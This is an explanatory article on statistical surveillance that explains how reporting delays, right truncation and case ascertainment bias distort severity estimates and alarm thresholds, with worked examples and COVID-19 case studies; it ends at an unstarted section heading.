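# Statistical alarm thresholds for detecting sudden rises in harm when outcome reports arrive late

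## Cases, serious outcomes and reporting delay

Statistical surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of counts of events, such as infections or deaths, to notice early when something has got worse. In *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, a handbook chapter on infectious diseases, Allévius and Höhle (2018) describe the decision, made each time new data arrive, of whether to raise an alarm given the recent history. They set aside the problem of late reports.

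Late reports matter most when the harm comes later than the event that leads to it. A laboratory can count an infection on the day of the positive test, but the health authority may not learn until weeks later that the patient has died. The first event is the *case*, and the later harm is the *serious outcome*. The *severity rate* is the probability that a case from a given date will lead to a serious outcome. If it suddenly doubles, the number of cases may not change, and most of the outcomes that would reveal the increase will not have been reported yet.

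The best-known severity rate in epidemiology is the case-fatality risk. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, define it as the probability that a case dies from the infection. They warn that its value depends on who qualifies as a case (anyone with evidence of infection, or only people with symptoms) and on how long after a person becomes a case their death still counts, which few publications state. Other fields face the same two choices. If a hospital begins to admit milder patients, its severity rate will fall even if its care does not change.

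In epidemics, the case is usually an infection and the serious outcome a hospital admission or a death. Germany counted COVID-19 admissions under the date of the positive test, and *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these counts sometimes kept changing for several weeks or months. In hospital monitoring, the case is an admission or an operation. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022), a study of hip replacements, reports that inspectors often judge results by survival one year after the procedure. In vaccine safety, the case is a vaccination and the outcome an adverse reaction, which a doctor may recognise and report only weeks later. With AI systems, the case is a use of the system and the outcome an injury or other serious harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham,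 Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in a public database of press reports.

### The two parts of the delay

The *reporting delay* runs from the case to when the monitor learns of its serious outcome. It is the time the harm takes to occur plus the time the report takes to arrive. Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish these two parts, observing that the list of cases in an ongoing epidemic always includes some people who will die but have not yet died, and others whose deaths nobody has yet reported. The delay for the German admissions also had both parts, first from positive test to admission and then from admission to report.

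The split matters for earlier warning because better administration can shorten only the second part, the reporting delay. In the Australian state of Victoria, laboratories and doctors must notify confirmed influenza within five days of diagnosis. Steiner, Grant and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting the start of an influenza outbreak*, estimate that confirmation generally follows the first record of the illness within a week. They were counting infections. If they had been counting influenza deaths, the same prompt notification would not have shortened the time from infection to death.

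To set an alarm, the monitor can usually combine the two parts. The monitor needs the *delay distribution*, the share of eventual serious outcomes that become known after 0, 1, 2 and more weeks.

### A worked example and the reporting triangle

Suppose a system records 1,000 cases every week, without delay. One per cent of them lead to a serious outcome, so each week's cases produce 10 serious outcomes on average. Reports of 20% of these outcomes arrive in the same week as the case, 30% after one week, 30% after two weeks and the last 20% after three, so every outcome is eventually reported. The mean delay is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.5 weeks. The figures that follow are expected values, and real counts would vary around them.

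A *cohort* is the cases from one week, followed together as their outcomes are reported. In the example, each cohort produces 2, 3, 3 and 2 reports in successive weeks. The table shows these reports by week of case and week of report, as of the end of the current week.

| Week of the case | Reports three weeks ago | Reports two weeks ago | Reports last week | Reports this week | Total so far | Still to come |
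|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Two weeks ago | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Last week | – | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| This week | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Epidemiologists call this arrangement the *reporting triangle*, after the shape of the filled cells. Many authors, including Johnson and colleagues, use columns for the length of the delay instead of the calendar week, which moves the missing cells to the bottom right corner without changing the information.

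The successive cohorts have totals of 10, 8, 5 and 2 serious outcomes. The apparent severity rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, although the true severity is the same throughout. The cause is *right truncation*, the absence from today's data of outcomes that will be reported later. It always makes the most recent period look mildest, and it hides a rise in severity in the weeks when an alarm would be most useful.

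Right truncation has a stricter meaning in research on delays. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, distinguish it from right censoring. Data are censored when the monitor has a case on file and knows that no outcome has occurred so far. They are truncated when a case enters the data only once its outcome has occurred, so that long delays are missing. A monitor with a full list of cases therefore holds censored data, while one who receives only death reports holds truncated data. Recent totals are too low in both situations. Charniga and colleagues recommend following cohorts forward from the first event, as in the rows of the table.

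The column for this week's reports adds up to 10, the correct long-run figure. Counting by date of report therefore avoids the false decline, but each week's figure mixes outcomes from four different cohorts.

On August 10, 2021, during a surge of COVID-19, Florida stopped counting deaths by the date it recorded them and began counting them by the date the person died. The Miami Herald, in *Florida changed its COVID-19 data, creating an ‘artificial decline’ in recent deaths* (2021), argued that the change made the pandemic appear to be in decline. Common Dreams (2021), drawing on the newspaper's analysis, reported that one update showed 46 new deaths a day over the previous week and that the old method would have shown far more. The Florida Department of Health (2021) called the charge completely incorrect and defended the date of death as the more precise and transparent basis. The department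 had a point about precision, since a count by date of death does show when people died once the reports are in. But the last few days of such a count are always incomplete, so a reader who takes them at face value will see a decline even during a surge.

If the severity rate doubles to 2% for all cases from week 0 onward, each new cohort will produce 20 serious outcomes, which arrive as 4, 6, 6 and 4. Older cohorts keep their 1% rate.

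| Week of the case | Reports in week 0 | Reports in week 1 | Reports in week 2 | Reports in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | – | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 4 |
| **All reports** | **12** | **15** | **18** | **20** |

The severity rate doubles in a single step, but expected weekly reports rise from 10 to 12 in week 0, then to 15, 18 and 20, so they do not double until week 3. In week 0, the only evidence of the change is two extra reports. Cohort totals at the end of that week are even more misleading, because they are 10, 8, 5 and 4 for the last four cohorts, which looks like an improvement.

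Comparing cohorts at the same age avoids the illusion caused by reporting delay. The newest cohort has 4 reports in its first week, compared with the normal 2. Another remedy is a *nowcast*, an estimate of the final count for a recent period made before all its reports have arrived.

### Three reasons for a rise in reports

Serious reports can rise even if cases have not become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts of AI incidents combine three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Abraham and colleagues draw the same distinction. *Exposure* is the amount of activity that could have produced harm, such as the number of cases, miles driven or conversations.

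The example makes the three reasons easy to write down. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of cases in week *t*, *s*(*t*) their severity rate, *f*(*d*) the share of reports that arrive after *d* weeks, and *c* the share of serious outcomes that anyone ever reports. The expected number of reports in week *t* is then

*R*(*t*) = *c* × [*N*(*t*)*s*(*t*)*f*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*s*(*t*−1)*f*(1) + *N*(*t*−2)*s*(*t*−2)*f*(2) + *N*(*t*−3)*s*(*t*−3)*f*(3)].

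More cases raise *N*, higher severity raises *s*, and better reporting raises *c* or shifts *f* towards short delays. The alarm is meant to detect only a rise in *s*. The table below shows how each change affects the weekly reports when it begins with the cases of week 0. The third row starts from a different baseline, with severity at 2% all along and only half of the outcomes ever reaching the monitor.

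| Change from week 0 | Before | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity doubles | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Cases double | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Reporting goes from half to complete | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| All reports arrive in the week of the case | 10 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The first three rows are identical, so no analysis of the reports alone could distinguish them. A doubling of cases is the easiest to rule out, because the monitor counts cases immediately and can see that there are 2,000. This requires a reliable case count, which is often missing. Allévius and Höhle note that many surveillance systems receive only positive tests, not the number of tests laboratories carried out, and that a spike may just reflect more testing.

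More complete reporting is much harder to rule out, because it does not change the number of cases. Publicity can cause it. *Reasons for changes in incidence rates or prevalence*, a page on the medical wiki Ganfyd, gives the example of media suggestions that oral polio vaccine causes sudden paralysis, which make patients with similar symptoms more likely to see a doctor and doctors more likely to report them. Such publicity may also prompt reports of outcomes from older cohorts, and the weekly count can then jump straight from 10 to 20. A jump that abrupt suggests, but does not prove, that reporting has changed. Higher severity in new cases alone would raise the first week's expected count only to 12, but a new danger might also harm people who became cases weeks earlier.

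Faster reporting can temporarily raise the count. Reports from new cohorts all arrive at once while those from old cohorts are still coming in, so the count rises to 18 and then falls back to 10. In the first week, this looks more alarming than a true doubling of severity. A monitor who knows only the report dates, not the case dates, cannot recognize the mistake until the count falls.

### Thresholds, false alarms and detection time

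To decide whether a count is unusual, the monitor needs a *baseline*, the count or rate expected when nothing has changed. In the example, the baseline is 10 reports a week. For notifiable diseases, the usual first step is to compare the current week's reports with those of the preceding weeks, according to *Lesson 5* of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The *alarm threshold* is the value of the monitored statistic at which the system raises an alarm.

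Steiner and colleagues report that Victoria's reference laboratory confirmed an average of 1.5 infections a week outside the influenza season. With a threshold of 6.5, the count would have set off *false alarms* in 5 of 156 such weeks, as no outbreak followed. When the target is severity, a false alarm is any alarm raised when the severity rate has not risen, even if a real growth in cases or a burst of publicity set it off.

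The *average run length* is the mean time to an alarm when nothing has changed, so a longer one means fewer false alarms. If every period has the same chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the average run length is one divided by that chance. This gives about 31 weeks for the Victorian threshold. A common rule from industrial quality control sets limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline. *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* puts the chance of a false alarm under this rule at 0.27% per observation and the average run length at about 370 observations, which is roughly a year of daily data or seven years of weekly data. The figure of 370 assumes that observations are independent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if the chance of a false alarm in each period is at most α, the average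 run length is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, whatever the dependence between periods. For a 0.27% chance, that minimum is about 186 observations.

Some charts, including the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, carry evidence over from one period to the next. The chance of an alarm this week depends on the chart's value last week, so Steiner and colleagues prefer the average run length to a weekly false-alarm rate. When they kept the threshold at 6.5 but replaced the weekly count with a running average that gave half its weight to the current week, the average run length rose to 556 weeks.

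A low false-alarm rate is of little use if the real alarm comes too late. *Detection time* is the time from the start of the true rise in severity to the alarm. Outside a simulation, nobody knows exactly when the rise began, so *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* describes adding an artificial epidemic to real clinic records on a chosen day and measuring the time to the first alarm that the unaltered records would not have produced.

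The reporting delay belongs to a single outcome and does not depend on the alarm rule, while the detection time changes with the threshold. In the example, the mean reporting delay is 1.5 weeks whatever threshold the monitor chooses. The expected count reaches a threshold of 12 reports in week 0, but about three in ten weeks with no rise in harm would also reach 12 by chance under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A threshold of 20 would produce a false alarm only about once in 290 weeks, but the expected count does not reach it until week 3. Allévius and Höhle write that alarms are useless when they come too often to investigate properly, and that missing an important outbreak can be fatal.

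Detection time can be shorter than the mean reporting delay, because half of a cohort's reports arrive by the end of the following week and an alarm need not wait for the rest. It can also be much longer if the rise is small or the threshold is high. No threshold can produce an alarm from outcomes before the first of them is reported. If the shortest delay in the example were three weeks instead of zero, the reports from weeks 0, 1 and 2 would not reflect the doubling.

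## Estimating severity before the outcomes are known

A monitor has to estimate how dangerous this week's cases are while most of their serious outcomes are still unreported. The usual estimates divide reported outcomes by cases, but they differ in which cases they include in the denominator. This choice determines how quickly a rise in severity shows up.

The formulas below use the notation of the worked example, with *N*(*t*) for cases, *s*(*t*) for severity, *f*(*d*) for the delay shares and *R*(*t*) for reports. They assume the monitor eventually learns of every serious outcome.

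### Outcomes so far over cases so far

The simplest estimate is the *crude ratio*, which divides all the outcomes reported so far by all the cases so far:

crude ratio = [*R*(1) + … + *R*(*t*)] / [*N*(1) + … + *N*(*t*)].

While an epidemic grows, right truncation makes the crude ratio of deaths to cases too low, because many cases are recent and their deaths may not be recorded yet. Lipsitch and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the ratio is too low by roughly the factor by which the epidemic grows during the delay. If deaths enter the database three weeks after the cases and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, the ratio is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

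Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, correct the ratio by working out how much of the eventual harm should already be visible. Let *F*(*d*) be the share of outcomes known within *d* weeks, so that *F*(*d*) = *f*(0) + … + *f*(*d*). The visible share for all cases so far is

*u*(*t*) = [*N*(*t*)*F*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*F*(1) + *N*(*t*−2)*F*(2) + …] / [*N*(*t*) + *N*(*t*−1) + *N*(*t*−2) + …],

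and the corrected estimate is the crude ratio divided by *u*(*t*). When cases grow exponentially at rate *r* and the delay has an exponential distribution with mean *T*, the visible share settles at 1/(1 + *rT*).

Nishiura and colleagues checked the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where 302 of 1,755 patients (17.2%) ultimately died. The corrected estimate from data up to March 27 was 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. Estimates from the very first days of the outbreak were too high. For H1N1 influenza in the United States in 2009, there were two deaths among 399 confirmed cases on May 1, which gave a crude fatality ratio of 0.50% and a corrected estimate of 1.23%. Two deaths are too few to estimate a delay distribution, so they used one from historical influenza data. Other plausible delays gave estimates between 0.81% and 4.48%.

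The same reasoning gives an upper limit on severity when there have been no deaths. If the number of cases multiplied by *u*(*t*) is *n*, the chance of seeing no deaths at severity *s* is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a limit of one minus the *n*th root of 0.05. With *n* = 300 and no deaths, a monitor can rule out a severity above about 1% at the 95% level.

The crude ratio is nearly useless for detecting a change, however, because it pools the entire history. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* (Qu, Lee and Lam, 2022) lists its two main limitations as the assumption of constant severity and the neglect of the delay. If monitoring in the worked example had begun 52 weeks before severity doubled, the crude ratio would be 0.97% just before the change and 1.02% at the end of week 3, after four weeks of doubled severity. Dividing by *u*(*t*) would raise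 the second figure only to 1.05%.

### The lagged and the convolutional ratio

To follow a changing severity rate, the monitor can count only the newest reports and compare them with the cases that probably produced them. The *lagged ratio* uses the cases from a single earlier week:

lagged ratio = *R*(*t*) / *N*(*t* − *ℓ*).

The lag *ℓ* represents the typical delay, and analysts often set it to the value at which the two series are most strongly correlated. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this estimator as the standard one for a time-varying severity rate in both research and public communication.

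Real delays vary from case to case, so this week's reports come from several cohorts. The *convolutional ratio* therefore spreads the denominator over past weeks in proportion to the delay distribution:

convolutional ratio = *R*(*t*) / [*N*(*t*)*f*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*f*(1) + *N*(*t*−2)*f*(2) + …].

The denominator is the number of reports the monitor would expect this week if every case led to a serious outcome. *Estimate time varying severity*, a guide to the cfr package for the statistical software R, describes a version that computes delay-corrected severity over a moving time window.

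In the worked example, cases stay at 1,000 a week and the delay shares add up to 1, so the denominator of the convolutional ratio is always 1,000. After severity jumps from 1% to 2%, the expected reports of 12, 15, 18 and 20 give ratios of 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.0%. The lagged ratio has the same four values because every week it could use as its denominator has 1,000 cases. Neither ratio shows the full change before week 3, even with a correct delay distribution, a complete case count and no random noise.

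The reason is an assumption in the formula. The expected number of reports is *N*(*t*)*s*(*t*)*f*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*s*(*t*−1)*f*(1) + …, with a different severity rate for each cohort. If all these rates are equal, the common rate factors out and dividing by the denominator recovers it exactly. If they differ, the division gives a weighted average of present and past severity, in which the cohort from *d* weeks ago has the weight

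*w*(*d*) = *N*(*t*−*d*)*f*(*d*) / [*N*(*t*)*f*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*f*(1) + *N*(*t*−2)*f*(2) + …].

The weights add up to 1. Subtracting the present severity rate *s*(*t*) from this average gives the bias, which Goldwasser derives for any severity curve:

bias = *w*(1)[*s*(*t*−1) − *s*(*t*)] + *w*(2)[*s*(*t*−2) − *s*(*t*)] + …

In week 0 of the example, the three older cohorts have 80% of the weight, and the severity of each is one percentage point lower than the new cohort's. The bias is therefore −0.8 points, so the estimate is 1.2% instead of 2%. The older cohorts' weight falls to 50% in week 1, 20% in week 2 and zero in week 3.

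The estimate is always too low when severity has been rising steadily and too high when it has been falling steadily. A longer delay increases this bias because it gives more weight to older cohorts. If every outcome arrives after exactly *ℓ* weeks, the ratio equals the severity *ℓ* weeks ago.

The convolutional ratio also depends on how case numbers are changing. If cases double in the same week that severity doubles, the new cohort carries more weight and the ratio in week 0 is 1.33%. If cases halve instead, the ratio is only 1.11%. A rise in severity is therefore harder to detect when use or infection is declining than when it is surging.

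### When the assumed delay is wrong

So far the convolutional ratio has had the correct delay distribution. Suppose that the monitor uses another distribution, *g*(*d*), instead. The numerator does not change, so the new estimate is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the two denominators:

*A*(*t*) = [*N*(*t*)*f*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*f*(1) + …] / [*N*(*t*)*g*(0) + *N*(*t*−1)*g*(1) + …].

If *B*(*t*) is the bias with the correct distribution, the expected estimate is now *A*(*t*)[*s*(*t*) + *B*(*t*)]. Subtracting *s*(*t*) gives Goldwasser's second formula:

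bias = *A*(*t*)*B*(*t*) + *s*(*t*)[*A*(*t*) − 1].

The first term rescales the bias from changing severity. The second is an additional error that appears even if severity is constant. It is zero when cases are steady, because *A*(*t*) is then 1 whatever delay the monitor assumes.

The lagged ratio is a convolutional ratio that assumes every outcome arrives after the same number of weeks, so its delay distribution is almost always wrong. The next table shows the effect during a surge in which cases double for three weeks and then fall back. Severity is 1% in every week, and the delays are those of the worked example.

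| Week | Cases | Expected reports | Lagged ratio, one-week lag | Lagged ratio, two-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 19 | 0.95% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 36 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 48 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 48 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 36 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 0.95% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
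| 9 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The convolutional ratio with the correct delays would be 1.0% throughout. Both lags are reasonable choices given the mean delay of 1.5 weeks, yet each makes severity appear to nearly double.

While cases rise quickly, the ratio with a two-week lag is 1.9% in week 2, because its denominator is a case count from before the surge but some of that week's reports already come from the surge. Once cases fall, the ratio drops to 0.6% one lag after the peak, when the denominator is the peak case count. When cases level out again, slow reports from the surge are still arriving but the denominator is back to normal. With the one-week lag, the ratio climbs to 1.9% in week 7, when nothing is changing. Goldwasser finds the same three distortions in COVID-19 data and considers the last the most jarring, because severity appears to jump when case numbers are lowest.

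Public measures that work, such as a lockdown, can also make a disease look deadlier for a few weeks. In *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias in the Estimation of the COVID-19 Case*, Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues (2020) point out that new cases fall first after a lockdown, while deaths continue among people diagnosed before it. In *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, Ge and Sun (2020) compared three ways of calculating fatality in a simulated epidemic and found all of them biased at the early stage. They advised taking the current course of the epidemic into account in any comparison.

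### How the ratios performed during COVID-19

Goldwasser tested both ratios on the hospital fatality rate, the share of COVID-19 hospital admissions that end in death. In one set of tests, he took real daily admissions in the United States and computed the deaths from a known severity curve and delay distribution. He added no random noise, so any gap between the estimated and true rates was bias.

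During the Omicron wave, the simulated lagged ratio, with a 16-day lag, showed all three distortions. It rose to 20% in early January 2022, as admissions surged and the true rate dropped to 15%. By the start of February it had fallen to 12.5%, although the true rate had hardly changed. Around the start of April, as admissions levelled out, it reached about 25% while the true rate was below 14%. A convolutional ratio with too short a delay distribution also rose, but only to 18%. In another simulation, with a constant true rate of 10%, the lagged ratio peaked at 13% when the mean delay was 12 days and at 15% when it was 24 days.

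The true fatality rate is not known for real deaths, so Goldwasser built a benchmark from a survey of 601 hospitals and scaled it up to account for deaths outside hospital. For November 2020 to December 2022, he compared it with two ratios calculated from the counts available at the time. One ratio used a 20-day lag, and the other used a delay distribution with a mean of 20 days. Before the Delta variant arrived, both ratios stayed near 20% for months after the benchmark had declined. When Delta pushed the fatality rate up in the summer of 2021, both were slow to rise, and he concludes that they failed as a warning of increased risk.

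In the spring of 2022, both ratios instead overestimated severity. The benchmark stayed around 15% until April and then fell to 9% within two months, but both ratios surged, and the lagged ratio approached 30%. Daily admissions had dropped from over 20,000 in mid-January to 1,500 by April 1, so falling severity, falling cases and a long delay all pushed the estimates up.

The benchmark depends on only a small share of hospitals, and Goldwasser suspects it is too high in late 2022. But two alternative benchmarks moved roughly in step with it, and the errors persisted when he used final counts instead of first ones or changed the smoothing. The choice of lag made more difference. A 28-day lag showed the Delta rise sooner but still produced the false surge in spring 2022. Counting deaths by date of death, which shortens the delay, reduced the errors considerably, but those counts came out too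 late for real-time use.

The lag that best matched admissions to reported deaths also changed, from only a few days during the Delta wave to more than 30 days during Omicron. Goldwasser simulated deaths with these shifting delays but calculated the lagged ratio using a single average lag of 18 days. The ratio reached 60% during Delta, three times the true rate. A monitor who estimates the delay distribution once and never updates it can therefore mistake a change in reporting speed for a change in severity.

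### Estimating the whole severity curve at once

Both ratios estimate severity one week at a time and assume it is constant over the length of the delay. *Deconvolution* drops this assumption and estimates the entire series of severity rates together, choosing the series that, combined with the delay distribution, best explains all the reports so far. *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, extending an earlier method by Qu, Lee and Lam.

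In their model, a case from *d* weeks ago produces a report this week with probability *s*(*t*−*d*)*f*(*d*), independently of other cases. Because these probabilities are small, the total number of reports approximately follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean *μ*(*t*) as before.

The likelihood of the observed reports is highest where the sum of *μ*(*t*) − *R*(*t*) log *μ*(*t*) over all weeks is lowest. By itself this does not determine the severity curve, since there are more unknown rates than observed counts, and wildly oscillating curves can fit as well as smooth ones. The method therefore adds a penalty for roughness, called *trend filtering*. In its simplest form the penalty is

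*λ* × [|*s*(2) − *s*(1)| + |*s*(3) − *s*(2)| + …].

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, the best solution sets most of them to exactly zero, so the estimated curve consists of flat stretches separated by a few jumps. Penalising changes of slope instead gives straight segments that meet at corners, and a third version gives smooth curved segments. The factor *λ* controls how much evidence a change requires. Goldwasser and colleagues hide every fifth day's deaths in turn and choose the *λ* that gives the best predictions of the hidden deaths.

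The newest severity rate needs extra constraints because only one count so far depends on it. The real-time version ties the last few rates to the trend just before them. It also penalises the squared difference between neighbouring rates, with a weight of 1/*F*(*d*) for the rate from *d* periods ago. With the delays of the worked example, the weights are 5 for the current week, 2 for last week, then 1.25 and 1. The method therefore pulls a cohort's severity more strongly towards that of its neighbours when fewer of its outcomes have arrived.

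Goldwasser and colleagues measured the error using real admissions from the 50 states and the whole country, with simulated deaths. In the real-time tests, they added extra noise to match what health agencies saw at the time. A "retrospective" estimate for a given day could also use later data. The errors are mean absolute errors in the hospital fatality rate, and the ranges cover the three forms of the penalty.

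| | Retrospective | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the lagged ratio | 1.66 points | 2.70 points |
| Error of the convolutional ratio | 0.83 points | 2.29 points |
| Error of deconvolution | 0.67–0.71 points | 1.85–1.98 points |
| Average reduction against the convolutional ratio | 12–16% | 11–17% |
| Average reduction against the lagged ratio | 54–56% | 24–29% |

The percentages are averages across regions, so they differ slightly from those calculated from the average errors. The summary of the paper's significance cites reductions of roughly 15% and 55%, but the second figure applies only to retrospective estimates. The right-hand column is the relevant one for an alarm, and it shows a useful but modest gain over a well-chosen convolutional ratio. Deconvolution and the convolutional ratio both used the true delay distribution in these tests. When Goldwasser and colleagues shifted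 the assumed mean delay by up to five days in the real-time tests, the errors grew but deconvolution remained the most accurate method.

The difference was easier to see in data on real deaths in Pennsylvania. At the peak of the winter wave in early 2021, the real-time ratios spiked to about 40%, while the deconvolution estimates stayed near 30%, in line with all the retrospective estimates.

This stability makes the method slower to respond to an abrupt change, a trade-off that Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated fatality rate changed gradually as one virus variant replaced another, so the errors in the table do not measure how well the method follows a sudden jump.

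The worked example shows roughly how long detection can be delayed. At the end of week 0, a curve that jumps from 1% to 2% fits the expected 12 reports only slightly better than a flat curve, raising the log-likelihood by 0.2. The gain grows to 1.3 after week 1, 3.9 after week 2 and 7.7 after week 3. If the penalty for a one-point jump is 2, the flat curve scores better than the full jump until week 2, although a smaller jump may appear earlier. The flat-stretch version also forces the newest rate to equal the one before it, so in real time it cannot show a jump in the week it happens. With daily data, this rule delays detection by only a day, far less than the delay caused by weak early evidence.

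Smoothing slows the ratios in the same way. In the real-time tests, the automatically selected smoothing window for both ratios was nearly always four weeks, the longest option, because shorter windows made the estimates too erratic. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that agencies would accept such long windows, since averaging over a month defeats the purpose of detecting changes quickly.

### Following individual cases

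All these estimates use weekly totals, so the monitor does not need to know which case led to which report. With individual records, the monitor can follow each case from its own starting date and treat cases with no serious outcome so far as censored.

The likelihood uses both the known outcomes and the censored cases. If a case led to an outcome that became known after *d* weeks, it contributes *s* × *f*(*d*). If nothing has arrived within *a* weeks, it contributes 1 − *s* × *F*(*a*), which is the chance that no report would have come by now. For a cohort of *N* cases of the same age, the severity rate that maximises this likelihood is

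(outcomes known so far) / [*N* × *F*(*a*)].

At the end of week 0 in the worked example, the new cohort of 1,000 cases has 4 known outcomes, and 20% of its outcomes should be known by then. The estimate is 4/(1,000 × 0.2) = 2%, which is correct. The convolutional ratio is 1.2%, because 8 of the 12 reports included come from older, milder cohorts.

The disadvantage is noise, because four reports are very few. A cohort with unchanged severity would produce at least four about one week in seven. The table compares the two approaches, with standard errors from the Poisson distribution. The estimate from new cohorts pools all cases since week 0, which makes it look somewhat better than it would in practice, because a real monitor would not know when the change began.

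| End of week | Convolutional ratio | Standard error | Estimate from new cohorts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.35 points | 2.0% | 1.00 points |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.39 points | 2.0% | 0.53 points |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.42 points | 2.0% | 0.37 points |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.45 points | 2.0% | 0.28 points |

Linking outcomes to cases removes the bias immediately, but the estimate remains imprecise until more outcomes are reported. In week 0, the estimate from new cohorts is only one standard error above the old rate of 1%. By week 2 it is almost three standard errors above that rate, while the convolutional ratio is less than two standard errors above it. The calculation requires only reports sorted by the date of the case, as in the reporting triangle, without names or full records. Nowcasting methods use the same information to correct recent counts for reports that have not yet arrived.

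A simpler approach, which Lipsitch and colleagues mention, is to analyse only cases old enough for any death to have reached the database. This requires only a maximum delay rather than a delay distribution, but it may leave very few cases early in an epidemic. In the example, the first cohort with doubled severity would not enter the analysis until week 3.

Censoring also distorts the estimated delay distribution. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, a model-based analysis from early in the pandemic, explains that in a growing epidemic most cases are recent, so the delays observed so far are mainly short ones. A monitor who treats these delays as typical will believe that nearly all outcomes are known. The estimate of *F*(*a*) will then be too large, and the estimated severity too low.

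The analysis should distinguish patients who have recovered from those whose outcome is not yet known. If the monitor classes recovered patients as censored in a standard survival analysis, it will overestimate fatality, because censored patients are treated as having the same risk of death as patients who are still ill.

Estimates that follow individuals can differ widely from ratios of population totals. Böttcher, Xia and Chou (2020) show this with a model of each kind in *Why estimating population-based case fatality rates during epidemics may be misleading*. In practice, analysts often cannot choose between the two. Goldwasser notes that during the pandemic the CDC's individual records left out several large regions, were updated monthly and lacked the survival status of many patients.

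### When the count misses mild cases

Correcting for delays does not remove the bias from an unrepresentative list of cases. People with severe symptoms are more likely to seek care, get tested and be recorded, which Lipsitch and colleagues call *preferential ascertainment* of severe cases. If a monitor learns of every serious outcome but records only a share *a* of all cases, the estimated severity is *s*/*a*, where *s* is the true severity, so recording half the cases doubles the estimate. Requiring a laboratory test can reduce the bias if testing reaches mild cases, or increase it if doctors mainly test the very ill.

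This bias pushes the crude ratio up while the reporting delay pushes it down, and the two can cancel. Suppose that severity is 1%, that the monitor records half of all cases and that half of the outcomes are still to come. The crude ratio is then the correct 1%, and adjusting it for the delay alone would give 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn, in the context of COVID-19, that removing one bias does not always make an estimate more accurate. On May 18, 2020, reported deaths divided by reported cases gave 6.6% worldwide, whereas an earlier analysis that also used wider testing data gave 1.38%.

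A monitor who only wants to detect a rise can tolerate missing cases as long as the missing share stays the same, because the baseline and the later estimates are then too high by the same factor. But a sudden change in who counts as a case can cause a false alarm. Suppose that in the worked example severity remains at 1%, but from week 0 a shortage of tests means that only half of the cases are recorded, while reports of serious outcomes continue at 10 a week. The convolutional ratio will rise to 1.11%, 1.33%, 1.67% and then 2.0%, nearly the same path as after a true doubling. Following individual cohorts does not help, since the recorded cases are more severe on average. The only clue is that the case count has halved, and a real decline in mild cases would look the same.

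A sudden increase in counted cases can mask a real rise in severity, because cases are the denominator of the severity estimate. On February 12, 2020, China began to count diagnoses based on symptoms as confirmed cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 600% increase in cases on that day. A jump of this size could hide a large increase in severity.

Surveillance data alone cannot show how many cases are missing. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing the contacts of infected people whether or not they have symptoms, so that whether a case is recorded depends less on how ill the person is. Goldwasser reduced the problem by counting hospital admissions, rather than positive tests, as cases. This helped because US hospitals had to report every COVID-19 admission, while the share of infections that tests detected kept changing. The resulting rate is easier to compare over time, but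 it leaves out people who died without being admitted.

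## Predicting the reports that have not yet arrived

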